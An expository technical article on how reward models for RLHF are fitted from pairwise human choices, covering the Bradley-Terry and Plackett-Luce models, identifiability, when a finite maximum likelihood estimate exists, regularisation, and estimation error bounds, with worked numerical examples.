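# Learning Reward Models from Pairwise Choices: The Log-Linear Model, Its Estimation Guarantees and What They Mean for Optimisation

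## How do pairwise choices become a reward model?

A reward model is a function that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. To fit one, developers of language models ask people to read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A statistical procedure then finds the scores that make those picks as probable as possible, and the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that Ernst Zermelo used the formula behind this statistical procedure in 1928 to rate chess players from their results, and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

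### The training pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence, which begins with a language model that has already learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts and the developers train the model to imitate them. Annotators then compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its expected score under the reward model. Developers use comparisons as well as imitation because good written answers are expensive, qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct wording to copy, and judging which of two answers is better is much easier than writing an ideal one.

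Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, gives only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which was both more accurate and much longer, and nobody could tell from this one choice which of the two mattered. Separating such explanations requires many comparisons and a model of how people choose.

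A few terms recur in everything that follows. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each response to a prompt; a language model is one. The reference policy, written π₀, is the model before anyone optimises it against the reward, usually the fine-tuned model. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal of the last training stage as choosing the policy π that maximises

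expected reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β is a positive number. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over responses y drawn from π for a prompt x, and it is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses and the optimised policy gives them 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence is 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5, or about 0.13. A larger β makes such a move more costly.

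Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a reward model. It draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, so the policy needs no further training. With either method, the learned reward only approximates what people want, and enough optimisation against it can make the responses worse.

### A small example

Suppose annotators care about only two features of a response, its accuracy in points on a grading scale and its length in hundreds of words. The vector φ holds these features. Suppose also that the true reward is the weighted sum θ·φ, with θ = (1.0, −0.1). Each extra point of accuracy then adds 1.0 to the reward, and each extra hundred words subtracts 0.1.

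Response A has accuracy 3 and is 200 words long. Response B has accuracy 2 and is 300 words long. Their rewards are 2.8 and 1.7. Subtracting B's features from A's gives the feature difference (1, −1), so the reward difference is 1.0 × 1 + (−0.1) × (−1) = 1.1.

A is better, but annotators are inconsistent and will sometimes pick B. The Bradley-Terry model fixes how often. It assumes that the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference of their rewards, so that

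P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any real number into a probability. Here σ(1.1) is 0.75, so annotators choose A three times in four.

Hamilton and colleagues collect more than a dozen arguments for the model, which sets the log-odds of a choice equal to a difference in reward. Two of them matter most for reward modelling, because one constrains the choices themselves and the other describes a process that could produce them.

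### The derivation from Luce's choice rule

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed his choice axiom in 1959. Let T be the full set of options and S any smaller set drawn from it. The axiom requires that

P(A chosen from S) = P(A chosen from T) / (sum of P(k chosen from T) over all k in S).

Removing options therefore rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, without changing the odds between any two remaining options.

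The Bradley-Terry model follows in a few lines. Give each option k a weight w(k) = c · P(k chosen from T), where c is any positive constant. Put the weights into the axiom and c cancels, which leaves

P(A chosen from S) = w(A) / (sum of w(k) over all k in S).

When S contains only A and B, the probability of choosing A is w(A)/(w(A) + w(B)). Because the weights are positive, we can define the reward as r(k) = log w(k). Dividing the numerator and denominator by w(A) then gives 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which is σ(r(A) − r(B)).

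In the example, the weights are e^2.8 ≈ 16.4 for A and e^1.7 ≈ 5.5 for B. A response C with accuracy 1 and 100 words has reward 0.9 and weight about 2.5. Adding C lowers A's share of the choices from 0.75 to 0.67 but leaves the odds of A against B at 3 to 1. The odds also multiply along a chain. They are 3.0 to 1 for A against B and 2.2 to 1 for B against C, so they must be 6.7 to 1 for A against C. In 1955, the statistician I. J. Good started from this multiplication rule and arrived at the same model.

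Luce defended the axiom for simple decisions. He thought that when people make a complex choice in stages, the result would probably depend on how they grouped the options, and real choices do sometimes violate the axiom.

### The derivation from noisy judgement

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents the other route as a random utility model, in which the annotator perceives the reward of each response plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. Economists use "utility" for what reinforcement learning researchers call "reward", as Koyejo points out in *Human Preference Models*.

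Everything now depends on the distribution of the error. Let the errors be independent, each with the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value at or below x is exp(−e^(−x)). This is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Write U(A) = r(A) + error for the perceived value of A, and again let w(A) = e^(r(A)). Then

P(U(A) ≤ x) = exp(−w(A) e^(−x)),

and differentiating gives the density w(A) e^(−x) exp(−w(A) e^(−x)). A wins when U(A) takes some value x and U(B) falls below it. Adding up over all x,

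P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−w(B) e^(−x)) · w(A) e^(−x) exp(−w(A) e^(−x)) dx.

The two exponentials combine. With W = w(A) + w(B), the expression becomes

P(A over B) = (w(A)/W) · ∫ W e^(−x) exp(−W e^(−x)) dx.

The remaining integrand is a Gumbel density, so it integrates to one, and the probability of choosing A is again w(A)/(w(A) + w(B)). Equivalently, the difference of two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the result in this form.

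Gumbel noise was a latecomer to this idea. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, had set out the noisy-comparison picture in 1927 with Gaussian errors. He started from the observation that people who judge the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions give different verdicts, and concluded that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate. In the simplest version of his model, Case V, every specimen's impression fluctuates by the same amount. With independent errors and that amount as the unit,

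P(A over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B))/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Thurstone was relaxed about the bell curve. The psychological scale was in his view an artificial construct, spaced out so that the impressions would come out normal, and he suggested trying other shapes.

Whether the errors are Gumbel or Gaussian hardly matters when two responses have similar rewards. At a reward difference of 1.1, A's probability of being chosen is 0.75 with Gumbel errors and 0.73 with Gaussian errors of the same spread. The two models differ proportionally more when one response is much better. At a reward difference of 5, the worse response has about 7 chances in 1,000 of being chosen with Gumbel errors and about 3 with Gaussian errors. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

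The arguments for preferring one shape come from outside the pairwise data. Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh, who treated a sensation as the product of many small stimuli. If the sensation is their average, it tends to a normal distribution and Thurstone's model follows. If it is their maximum, it tends to one of the extreme-value distributions, of which the Gumbel is the best known, and the Bradley-Terry model follows. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a less speculative argument. A person choosing one drink from a table with a coffee, a tea and a milk should be just as likely to take coffee if the table holds ten identical cups of each. Yellott proved that, among models with independent and identically distributed errors, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for any number of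 copies. Yellott also showed that pairwise choices alone cannot single out the Gumbel distribution, since some other, rather contrived distributions give the same pairwise probabilities. Once an experiment also includes choices among three options, the Gumbel is the only error distribution that satisfies Luce's axiom.

The pairwise data in a typical RLHF project give little reason to prefer Luce's model over Thurstone's, but Luce's is more convenient. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that the rule is equivalent to the multinomial logit, the standard tool for choice data in economics since Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s. Reward modelling can therefore draw on decades of existing theory and software.

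### The log-linear form and the likelihood

The convenience shows as soon as the reward is linear in known features, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). Luce's rule then makes the probability of choosing response y from a set of options proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)):

P(y chosen) = exp(θ·φ(x, y)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the options. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) models a user who picks a favourite from K options in this way. Taking logarithms gives log P(y chosen) = θ·φ(x, y) − log Z. Apart from the normalising term log Z, the log-probability is linear in θ, and statisticians call such a model log-linear.

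With two options, Z drops out of the odds altogether:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = θ·φ(A) − θ·φ(B) = θ·δ, where δ = φ(A) − φ(B).

This is logistic regression, as Liu and colleagues observe. The entries of the feature difference δ are the predictors, and the outcome is whether A won. The regression has no intercept, because an intercept would be a preference for whichever response the annotator saw listed as A.

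To write the likelihood, let δᵢ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one in comparison i. If the n choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the terms σ(θ·δᵢ), and its logarithm is

ℓ(θ) = log σ(θ·δ₁) + log σ(θ·δ₂) + … + log σ(θ·δₙ).

The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that maximises ℓ. Machine learning papers usually express this as minimising the training loss −ℓ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the standard reward-model loss as maximum likelihood for a binary logit model.

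Each comparison contributes (1 − σ(θ·δᵢ)) δᵢ to the gradient of ℓ. This is the feature difference multiplied by the probability that the current model gave to the opposite choice. At θ = (0, 0), every choice has probability one half, so choosing A over B contributes 0.5 × (1, −1), which raises the weight on accuracy and lowers the weight on length. At the true θ, a choice of A contributes 0.25 × (1, −1) and a choice of B contributes 0.75 × (−1, 1). A wins three times as often as B, so the contributions cancel on average.

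### Rankings of several responses

Annotators sometimes rank a handful of responses instead of choosing between two. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a sequence of choices. The annotator picks the best response from the whole set under Luce's rule, sets it aside, picks the best of those left, and carries on until one remains. The probability of a ranking of K responses, where y₁ is the top one, is

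P(y₁, then y₂, …, then y_K) = the product over positions k of w(yₖ) / (w(yₖ) + w(yₖ₊₁) + … + w(y_K)),

with w = exp(θ·φ) as before. For A, B and C, the chance that A comes first is 0.67 and the chance that B then beats C is 0.69, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.47. With K = 2 the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established the pipeline, OpenAI split each ranking into all K(K−1)/2 pairs and fitted the Bradley-Terry likelihood to those, which is simpler than fitting the full ranking likelihood. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes this method and compares it with the full ranking likelihood. In the example, the three responses give three pairs, whose probabilities multiply to 0.45, a little below the Plackett-Luce figure. The product is lower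 because treating the pairs as independent leaves some probability for circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can produce. Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge on the right parameter, with the full ranking likelihood making somewhat better use of the same data.

### A language model as the scorer

In practice, the features come from a language model, which converts the prompt and response together into a long list of internal numbers, such as the activations at the final token. According to Liu and colleagues, this list has 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. To build a reward model, developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with a scalar head, a single set of weights that maps the list to one number. If φ(x, y) is the list and θ is the head's weights, the score is θ·φ(x, y), as in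 the example with accuracy and length, but with thousands of features instead of two and no labels on any of them.

If the developers freeze the language model and train only the head, the result is exactly a log-linear model. *From Weights to Words* (2026) fits a linear utility to judgements about moral dilemmas, using features from a frozen language encoder. Most large reward models instead train the whole network on the comparisons. The log-odds of a choice still equal a difference in reward and the likelihood keeps its form, but φ now changes during training, so the reward is no longer linear in all the parameters being fitted. Zhu and colleagues say they hold φ fixed to simplify the analysis, although InstructGPT's developers could train it too. Chen and colleagues also assume a linear reward in their theory of RLHF.

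## What do the choices determine, and when does a best fit exist?

The likelihood depends on θ only through the reward differences θ·δᵢ for the pairs that annotators compared. Two weight vectors that give the same differences for those pairs fit the data equally well, even if they give different results for every other pair. The likelihood can also have no maximum, in which case the fitted weights grow for as long as training continues.

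### What the choices leave open

Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged, so it changes no choice probability. Liu and colleagues point out that choices also can't determine the weight of a constant feature, because it cancels from every comparison. The same is true of any feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic. If a proof scores 4 and a poem written for a different prompt scores 2, the scores therefore give no reason to think the proof is better. Adding a constant to a prompt's rewards does no harm when developers train a policy, because it changes every policy's expected reward equally. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test, under which an ambiguity is harmless if every reward function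 that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

The scale of the reward is a convention too. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) divide the reward difference by a noise level s, so the probability of a choice is σ(θ·δ/s). Annotators with weights (2.0, −0.2) and s = 2 have the same choice probabilities as annotators with weights (1.0, −0.1) and s = 1. Shah and colleagues assume s is known, and reward modellers set it to 1. With s fixed at 1, the fitted weights would double if the annotators' actual noise level halved and their values stayed the same. Economists also have to fix the scale of utility before they can estimate it, as the textbook chapter *Multiple Choice* explains.

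This does not affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, but it does affect training with a KL penalty, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, once the noise level is fixed, noisy comparisons of the Bradley-Terry kind determine the sizes of reward differences, whereas noise-free comparisons determine little more than a ranking. The sizes matter when a policy mixes responses. If the rewards for A, B and C are 2.8, 1.7 and 0.9, an even mixture of A and C earns 1.85 on average, which is more than always giving B. If B's reward were 2.5, the ranking would be the same but always giving B would earn more than the mixture. However, inferring the sizes depends entirely on the assumed shape of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not determine them.

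The choices leave a more serious ambiguity when the compared pairs lack variety. Suppose that in every pair the more accurate response was also longer, by exactly 100 words per point of accuracy. With length measured in hundreds of words, every feature difference is then a multiple of (1, 1), and only the sum of the two weights affects the choices. The true weights, (1.0, −0.1), sum to 0.9, as do (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 0.9). Adding 300 words to a response without changing its accuracy lowers its reward by 0.3 under the true weights but raises it by 1.35 or 2.7 under the others. More comparisons of the same kind would not show which weights are right.

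The comparison covariance shows where such gaps lie. It is the average outer product of the feature differences,

Σ = (1/n) (δ₁δ₁ᵀ + δ₂δ₂ᵀ + … + δₙδₙᵀ).

For any direction v, vᵀΣv is the average of (v·δᵢ)². It is zero exactly when no compared pair differs along v, and moving θ along such a v does not change the likelihood. The choices can therefore determine all the weights only if Σ is invertible. In the example where accuracy and length rise together, vᵀΣv is zero for v = (1, −1).

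Rankings of chess players or sports teams are a special case, in which each item has its own reward and there are no other features. Each δ then has 1 in the winner's position, −1 in the loser's and 0 elsewhere. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so statisticians impose a constraint, usually that the rewards sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that any linear constraint works if its coefficients do not sum to zero. The comparison graph joins every two items that someone compared. If it splits into separate pieces, as it does when the items are responses to different prompts, each piece has its own free constant.

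Zhu and colleagues require the entries of θ to sum to zero so that the data can identify it. This constraint suits a model with one parameter per item, but not one with general features. In the running example, it would rule out the true weights. Worse, when accuracy and length rise together, the data determine only the sum of the weights, which the constraint would set to zero.

### The shape of the likelihood

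The gradient of the log-likelihood is the sum of the contributions (1 − σ(θ·δᵢ)) δᵢ from the individual comparisons. The slope of the logistic function is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), so differentiating once more gives the Hessian,

∇²ℓ(θ) = − sum over i of σ(θ·δᵢ)(1 − σ(θ·δᵢ)) δᵢδᵢᵀ.

The second derivative of −ℓ along any direction v is therefore a sum of nonnegative terms σ(1 − σ)(v·δᵢ)², so −ℓ is convex and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The second derivative is zero only if v·δᵢ = 0 in every comparison. If Σ is invertible, no nonzero v satisfies this, so −ℓ has at most one minimum.

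Apart from its sign and the factor 1/n, the Hessian is Σ with each comparison weighted by the slope of the logistic function. The weight is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.19 for a choice with odds of 3 to 1, and less than 0.007 at a reward difference of 5, so lopsided comparisons add very little curvature. The winner's identity does not matter, because swapping winner and loser reverses the sign of δ but changes neither the slope nor the outer product. For the version with one reward per item, *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) uses the same matrix to measure how the pattern of comparisons and the gaps between items jointly affect the estimate.

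Setting the gradient to zero gives the condition for the best fit. Let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be the two responses in comparison i, and let pᵢ be the fitted probability of choosing Aᵢ. The condition rearranges to

sum of φ(chosen response) = sum of [pᵢ φ(Aᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) φ(Bᵢ)].

The left side sums the feature vectors of the items annotators chose, and the right side is their expected sum under the fitted model for the same pairs. Subtracting φ(Bᵢ) from both sides for each comparison gives the same equality for feature differences. Every log-linear model has this property, because the gradient of log Z is the model's expected feature vector. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) explains that, with one reward per item, each team's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won.

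Suppose annotators choose A over B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B over C in 69 of another 100. The feature differences are (1, −1) and (1, 2). They point in different directions, so two weights can match both shares exactly. This requires

θ₁ − θ₂ = log(75/25) = 1.10 and θ₁ + 2θ₂ = log(69/31) = 0.80,

and the solution is (1.00, −0.10), the true weights. The chosen responses average 2.22 points of accuracy and 231.5 words, and so do the fitted model's expected choices. If annotators also compared A with C, there would be three shares and only two weights. The fit would still match the average features, but it would usually miss the individual shares.

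### When the best fit is infinite

A convex function need not have a minimum; e^(−t), for example, has none. Suppose annotators compare two responses five times and one response wins four times. The fitted probability that it wins is 4/5, and the reward difference is log 4, about 1.39. If it wins all five times, the likelihood is σ(t)⁵, where t is the reward difference. The likelihood keeps rising as t grows, from 0.53 at t = 2 to 0.97 at t = 5 and 0.9998 at t = 10. For the expected number of wins to equal the observed five, the probability would have to be exactly 1, which no finite reward difference gives.

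A beats B with probability 0.75, so it wins all five comparisons 24% of the time, even though the true difference is only 1.1. Hunter (2004) cautions in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* against treating the usual standard errors as true standard deviations, because the estimate for any item has some chance of being infinite.

In 1957 L. R. Ford found the exact condition for a finite best fit when each item has its own reward. For every way of dividing the items into two non-empty groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each comparison, a path of arrows must lead from every item to every other. If one group won all its comparisons with the other, raising all of its rewards by the same amount would leave the odds within each group unchanged and make the observed results between the groups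 more probable, so the likelihood would have no maximum. A connected comparison graph is enough to rule out a tie between two best fits, but a finite best fit also requires wins in both directions between every such pair of groups.

Hunter encountered this problem in data from the 2002 NASCAR season, which had 87 drivers and 36 races. Four drivers had finished last in every race they entered, and Hunter had to remove them before fitting the model to the other 83. Butler and Whelan preferred to keep such competitors and report which fitted probabilities are 0 or 1. Their method follows the paths of arrows between two teams. If paths run both ways, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If paths run in only one direction, it is 0 or 1, and if there is no path, any value is consistent with the data. They recommend checking this first, since an infinite estimate is the usual reason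 that an iterative fit reaches its step limit. *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models* (2025) likewise treats the existence of a best fit as something to establish before using the estimates to rank items.

Ford's condition depends on the results of the comparisons, so it can't be checked in advance. Bong and Rinaldo proved that for d items and n comparisons, the condition fails with probability at most 2/√d if the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian of −ℓ/n at the true rewards is at least 2 log(d)/n. If annotators compare every pair among 100 items once, the chance of failure is therefore at most 20% when no two rewards differ by more than about 2.1.

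A separate reward for each response would be hopeless for language models. Most responses appear in only one comparison, so the winner has won everything. Shared features make estimation possible, and the condition then concerns the weights. The primary source is Albert and Anderson (1984), *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*. With δᵢ as the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, a unique finite estimate exists exactly when

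for every v other than zero, v·δᵢ < 0 in at least one comparison.

If some v breaks this rule, moving θ along v never lowers the likelihood, so there is no single best finite θ. If no v breaks it, the likelihood falls towards zero in every direction, so it must peak at some finite θ.

Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C and A over C, once each. The feature differences are (1, −1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and v = (1, 0) gives a positive number for each. Accuracy alone therefore predicts all three choices, and the fitted weights become infinite, which statisticians call complete separation. If an annotator also chooses C over B, accuracy no longer predicts every choice, but v = (2, −1) gives zero for both comparisons of B with C and a positive number for both of A's wins. This is called quasi-complete separation. The odds between B and C stay finite, while A's odds against either grow without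 limit. Adding one choice of B over A makes the estimate finite.

Separation is much more likely when there are many features. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, recount Thomas Cover's result for labels assigned by coin flips. In large samples, and under certain conditions on how the features vary, some set of weights almost surely predicts every label when there are more than half as many features as observations. If the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B behaved like Cover's, a linear reward could explain every choice in a dataset of fewer than about 8,000 comparisons, even if annotators had chosen at random. Candès and Sur proved that, for Gaussian features, a finite estimate requires more comparisons per feature when the choices depend more strongly on the features. If annotators always chose the better response, no amount of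 data would make the estimate finite.

### Bounds and penalties

One way to guarantee a best fit is to allow only weights whose norm is at most some number R. This set is closed and bounded, so the likelihood, which is continuous, reaches a maximum on it. When the data are separated, though, the estimate lies on the boundary, and its size reflects the choice of R more than the data. The best fit also may not be unique. If accuracy and length always rise by the same amount, all weights within the bound that have the same sum fit equally well.

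The bound biases the estimates even when the true rewards lie within it. In *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019) simulated five comparisons per pair among 25 items with true rewards spread evenly from −1 to 1, and restricted the estimates to the same range. Over 5,000 runs, the fit underrated the best items and overrated the worst. An item whose true reward is 1 can never have an estimate above 1, so its average estimate is too low. Widening the range to −2 to 2 removed most of the bias. Wang and colleagues also proved that any fixed widening makes the worst bias shrink faster as data accumulate, without slowing the fall in mean squared error.

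Removing the bound altogether makes the mean squared error of maximum likelihood infinite, because there is some chance that an item goes undefeated. Shah and colleagues showed that if the true rewards can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case error of any estimator is unlimited. Bong and Rinaldo object that in many applications nobody knows a suitable bound. Wang and colleagues' result implies that a guess above the true bound is safer than one that matches it exactly.

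A ridge penalty subtracts (λ/2)‖θ‖² from the log-likelihood, for some positive λ. This adds λ to the curvature of −ℓ in every direction, so a finite estimate always exists and is unique. The condition for the best fit changes to

observed features − expected features = λθ,

with both totals taken over all comparisons. The fitted model therefore understates the pattern in the choices. With λ = 1 and the penalty applied to a single reward difference, five wins out of five give 1.18 instead of infinity, and four out of five give 0.68 instead of 1.39. For 400 wins out of 500 the estimate is 1.37, so a fixed penalty matters less and less as data accumulate.

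The penalty affects the estimate in directions that the data leave undetermined, however much data there is. When accuracy and length rise together, the estimated weights approach (0.45, 0.45), the smallest weights that sum to 0.9, as the data grow and the penalty weakens. This estimate is unique, but it rewards length, which the annotators dislike. It also depends on the units. If developers measured length in single words instead of hundreds, the estimate under the same penalty would attribute almost all of the 0.9 to length, even though the annotators' choices were the same.

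## How close is the fitted parameter to the true one?

If the weights are bounded, a best fit always exists. Zhu and colleagues proved how close it comes to the true weights after n comparisons, assuming that the reward is linear and that annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but only in directions along which the compared responses differed. The guarantee is much weaker when choices are nearly certain.

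### The guarantee

Let θ₀ denote the true weights and θ̂ the estimate, which maximises the likelihood over all weights with norm at most R. The true weights must also lie within this bound. The error is Δ = θ̂ − θ₀. The data-weighted error, √(ΔᵀΣΔ), is the root mean square, over the compared pairs, of Δ·δᵢ, the error in the estimated reward difference for pair i.

The guarantee is Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues' paper. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − η,

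√(Δᵀ(Σ + λI)Δ) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/η)) / (γ²n) + λR² ).

Here d is the number of features, η is the chance that the bound fails, and I is the identity matrix. The curvature constant γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences that the allowed weights can produce. C is a fixed number, the same for every problem, whose value the lemma leaves open. (The paper has B for R and δ for η.)

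This λ adds λ‖Δ‖² to the squared error so that the formula still works when Σ is not invertible. Unlike the ridge penalty, it is not used in the fitting. If Σ is invertible, λ can be zero. Otherwise, setting λ = (d + log(1/η))/(R²γ²n) makes the two terms under the root equal, so the bound keeps the same order.

If accuracy and length always rise together by the same amount, a fit of (0.45, 0.45) has zero data-weighted error when the true parameter is (1.0, −0.1). The guarantee therefore holds even though the fitted weight on length has the wrong sign.

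When there are many features, raising the confidence level requires only slightly more comparisons. With 4,096 features, lowering the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% raises d + log(1/η) only from 4,099 to 4,103. Halving the error, however, takes four times as many comparisons.

### Why the bound holds

The proof shows that the loss has a small slope at the true weights and curves upwards from there, so its minimum cannot be far away. Let f = −ℓ/n be the average loss and g its gradient at θ₀. For this argument, let δᵢ be the first response's features minus the second's, regardless of which won, which leaves Σ unchanged.

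**The gradient at the truth is small.** Let pᵢ = σ(θ₀·δᵢ) be the true probability that the annotator chooses the first response. Define the noise εᵢ as 1 − pᵢ if the annotator does so and −pᵢ otherwise. Then

g = −(1/n)(ε₁δ₁ + … + εₙδₙ).

Each εᵢ has mean zero and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/4. Let M = Σ + λI and G = √(gᵀM⁻¹g). The choices are independent, so the cross terms in G² average to zero, and

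average of G² ≤ (1/4n) · trace(M⁻¹Σ) ≤ d/(4n).

The trace is the sum of s/(s + λ) over the d eigenvalues s of Σ. No term exceeds 1, so the sum is at most d. This is how the number of features enters the guarantee. An inequality for quadratic forms, which Hsu, Kakade and Zhang published in 2012, turns the average into a statement about a single dataset. With probability at least 1 − η,

G² ≤ (d + 2√(d log(1/η)) + 2 log(1/η)) / (4n),

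which is at most a constant times (d + log(1/η))/n.

**The loss curves by at least γ along Σ.** The Hessian of f is Σ with each comparison weighted by the slope of the logistic function, and within the allowed set no slope is below γ. Moving from θ₀ to θ̂ therefore changes the gradient by enough that

(∇f(θ̂) − g)·Δ ≥ γ ΔᵀΣΔ.

**The two facts bound the error.** Since θ̂ minimises f over a convex set that contains θ₀, a small step from θ̂ towards θ₀ cannot lower the loss to first order. This means that ∇f(θ̂)·Δ ≤ 0, and so γ ΔᵀΣΔ ≤ −g·Δ. Write z = √(ΔᵀMΔ) for the error on the left of the guarantee. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, −g·Δ is at most Gz. Adding γλ‖Δ‖² to both sides, and using the fact that two vectors of norm at most R are at most 2R apart, gives

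γz² ≤ Gz + 4γλR².

Solving this quadratic inequality gives z ≤ G/γ + 2R√λ, and substituting the bound on G completes the proof. Zhu and colleagues follow the same steps, except that they compare values of the loss where this proof compares slopes. Comparing slopes also gives an explicit constant. When Σ is invertible, the mean squared data-weighted error is at most d/(4γ²n).

### A lower bound for every estimator

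The lemma generalises Theorem 1 of Shah and colleagues, which covers the case where each item has its own reward and Σ is determined by the comparison graph. With the noise level set to 1, they proved that for every t ≥ 1 the squared data-weighted error exceeds

t · c · (0.25/γ)² · d/(γ²n)

with probability at most e^(−t), where c is a constant. Confidence multiplies the number of parameters in this version instead of adding to it. For 4,096 parameters and a failure probability of 0.1%, d · log(1/η) is about 28,000, against 4,103 for d + log(1/η). The later lemma also removes the factor (0.25/γ)², which Shah and colleagues needed because their theorem covers other noise distributions as well as the logistic.

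Their theorem also gives a lower bound, which the lemma does not. Once n is large enough, every estimator has an expected squared data-weighted error of at least a constant times γd/n for some true rewards in the allowed range. Maximum likelihood therefore has the best possible dependence on d and n.

Two nearby sets of weights produce similar choices, which limits how accurately the weights can be estimated. For one comparison, the KL divergence between the choice probabilities under θ and θ′ is at most (θ·δ − θ′·δ)²/8. For n comparisons, the total is at most n/8 times the squared data-weighted distance between θ and θ′. If that distance is 2/√n, the total is at most 1/2 for any n, so even the best test would often confuse the two. In d dimensions, the number of candidates that can be placed about √(d/n) apart grows exponentially with d, and n choices cannot reliably distinguish them. Zhu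 and colleagues note that the same kind of argument shows that their rate is optimal.

The bounds match only if γ is treated as a constant. As γ falls, the upper bound rises and the lower bound falls, so we can't tell from them how much near-certain choices must increase the estimation error.

### Standard errors in large samples

For large n there is a more exact description. Near the truth the loss is almost quadratic, so its gradient at θ̂ is about g + JΔ, where

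J = average of σ(θ₀·δᵢ)(1 − σ(θ₀·δᵢ)) δᵢδᵢᵀ.

This matrix is the Fisher information per comparison. It is also the Hessian of the average loss at the true weights. If the estimate lies inside the bound, its gradient is zero and Δ ≈ −J⁻¹g. The noise in each comparison has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which equals the slope of the logistic function there, so g has covariance J/n. The error then has covariance J⁻¹/n, and

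√n(θ̂ − θ₀) tends to a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance J⁻¹.

The result requires J to approach an invertible limit and θ₀ to lie strictly inside the bound. The standard error of a weight is the square root of the corresponding diagonal entry of J⁻¹/n.

Take n = 10,000 comparisons in the running example. Let the feature differences have mean zero, variance 1 for accuracy and 0.01 for length, and no correlation. The length variance corresponds to a typical gap of only 10 words. If the choices are nearly even, every slope is about 0.25, so J has 0.25 and 0.0025 on its diagonal. The standard errors are

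√(4/10,000) = 0.02 for accuracy and √(400/10,000) = 0.2 for length.

If the accuracy differences follow a normal distribution, some choices are noticeably uneven, and the figures rise to about 0.026 and 0.22.

An approximate 95% interval for the accuracy weight runs from 0.96 to 1.04. For the length weight it runs from −0.5 to 0.3, so the data do not show whether annotators prefer short or long responses. About 31% of datasets like this one would give length a positive weight. Reducing the length weight's standard error to half the size of the true weight would take 160,000 comparisons of the same kind.

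The data-weighted error does not show this difference between the weights, because each contributes 0.02 to it (0.02 × 1 and 0.2 × 0.1). Together they combine to only about 0.028. But for a pair that differs by 500 words instead of 10, a typical error in the length weight shifts the reward difference by 1.0.

Asking annotators for a choice instead of a number loses surprisingly little accuracy. Shah and colleagues found that, apart from constants, the error depends on d and n in the same way for both methods. Under the Gumbel model, the perceived reward difference has variance π²/3, or about 3.3. If annotators could report that difference as a number, least squares would have error covariance 3.3 Σ⁻¹/n. For near-even choices, maximum likelihood has error covariance 4 Σ⁻¹/n, so 100 choices give about the same accuracy as 82 numerical reports.

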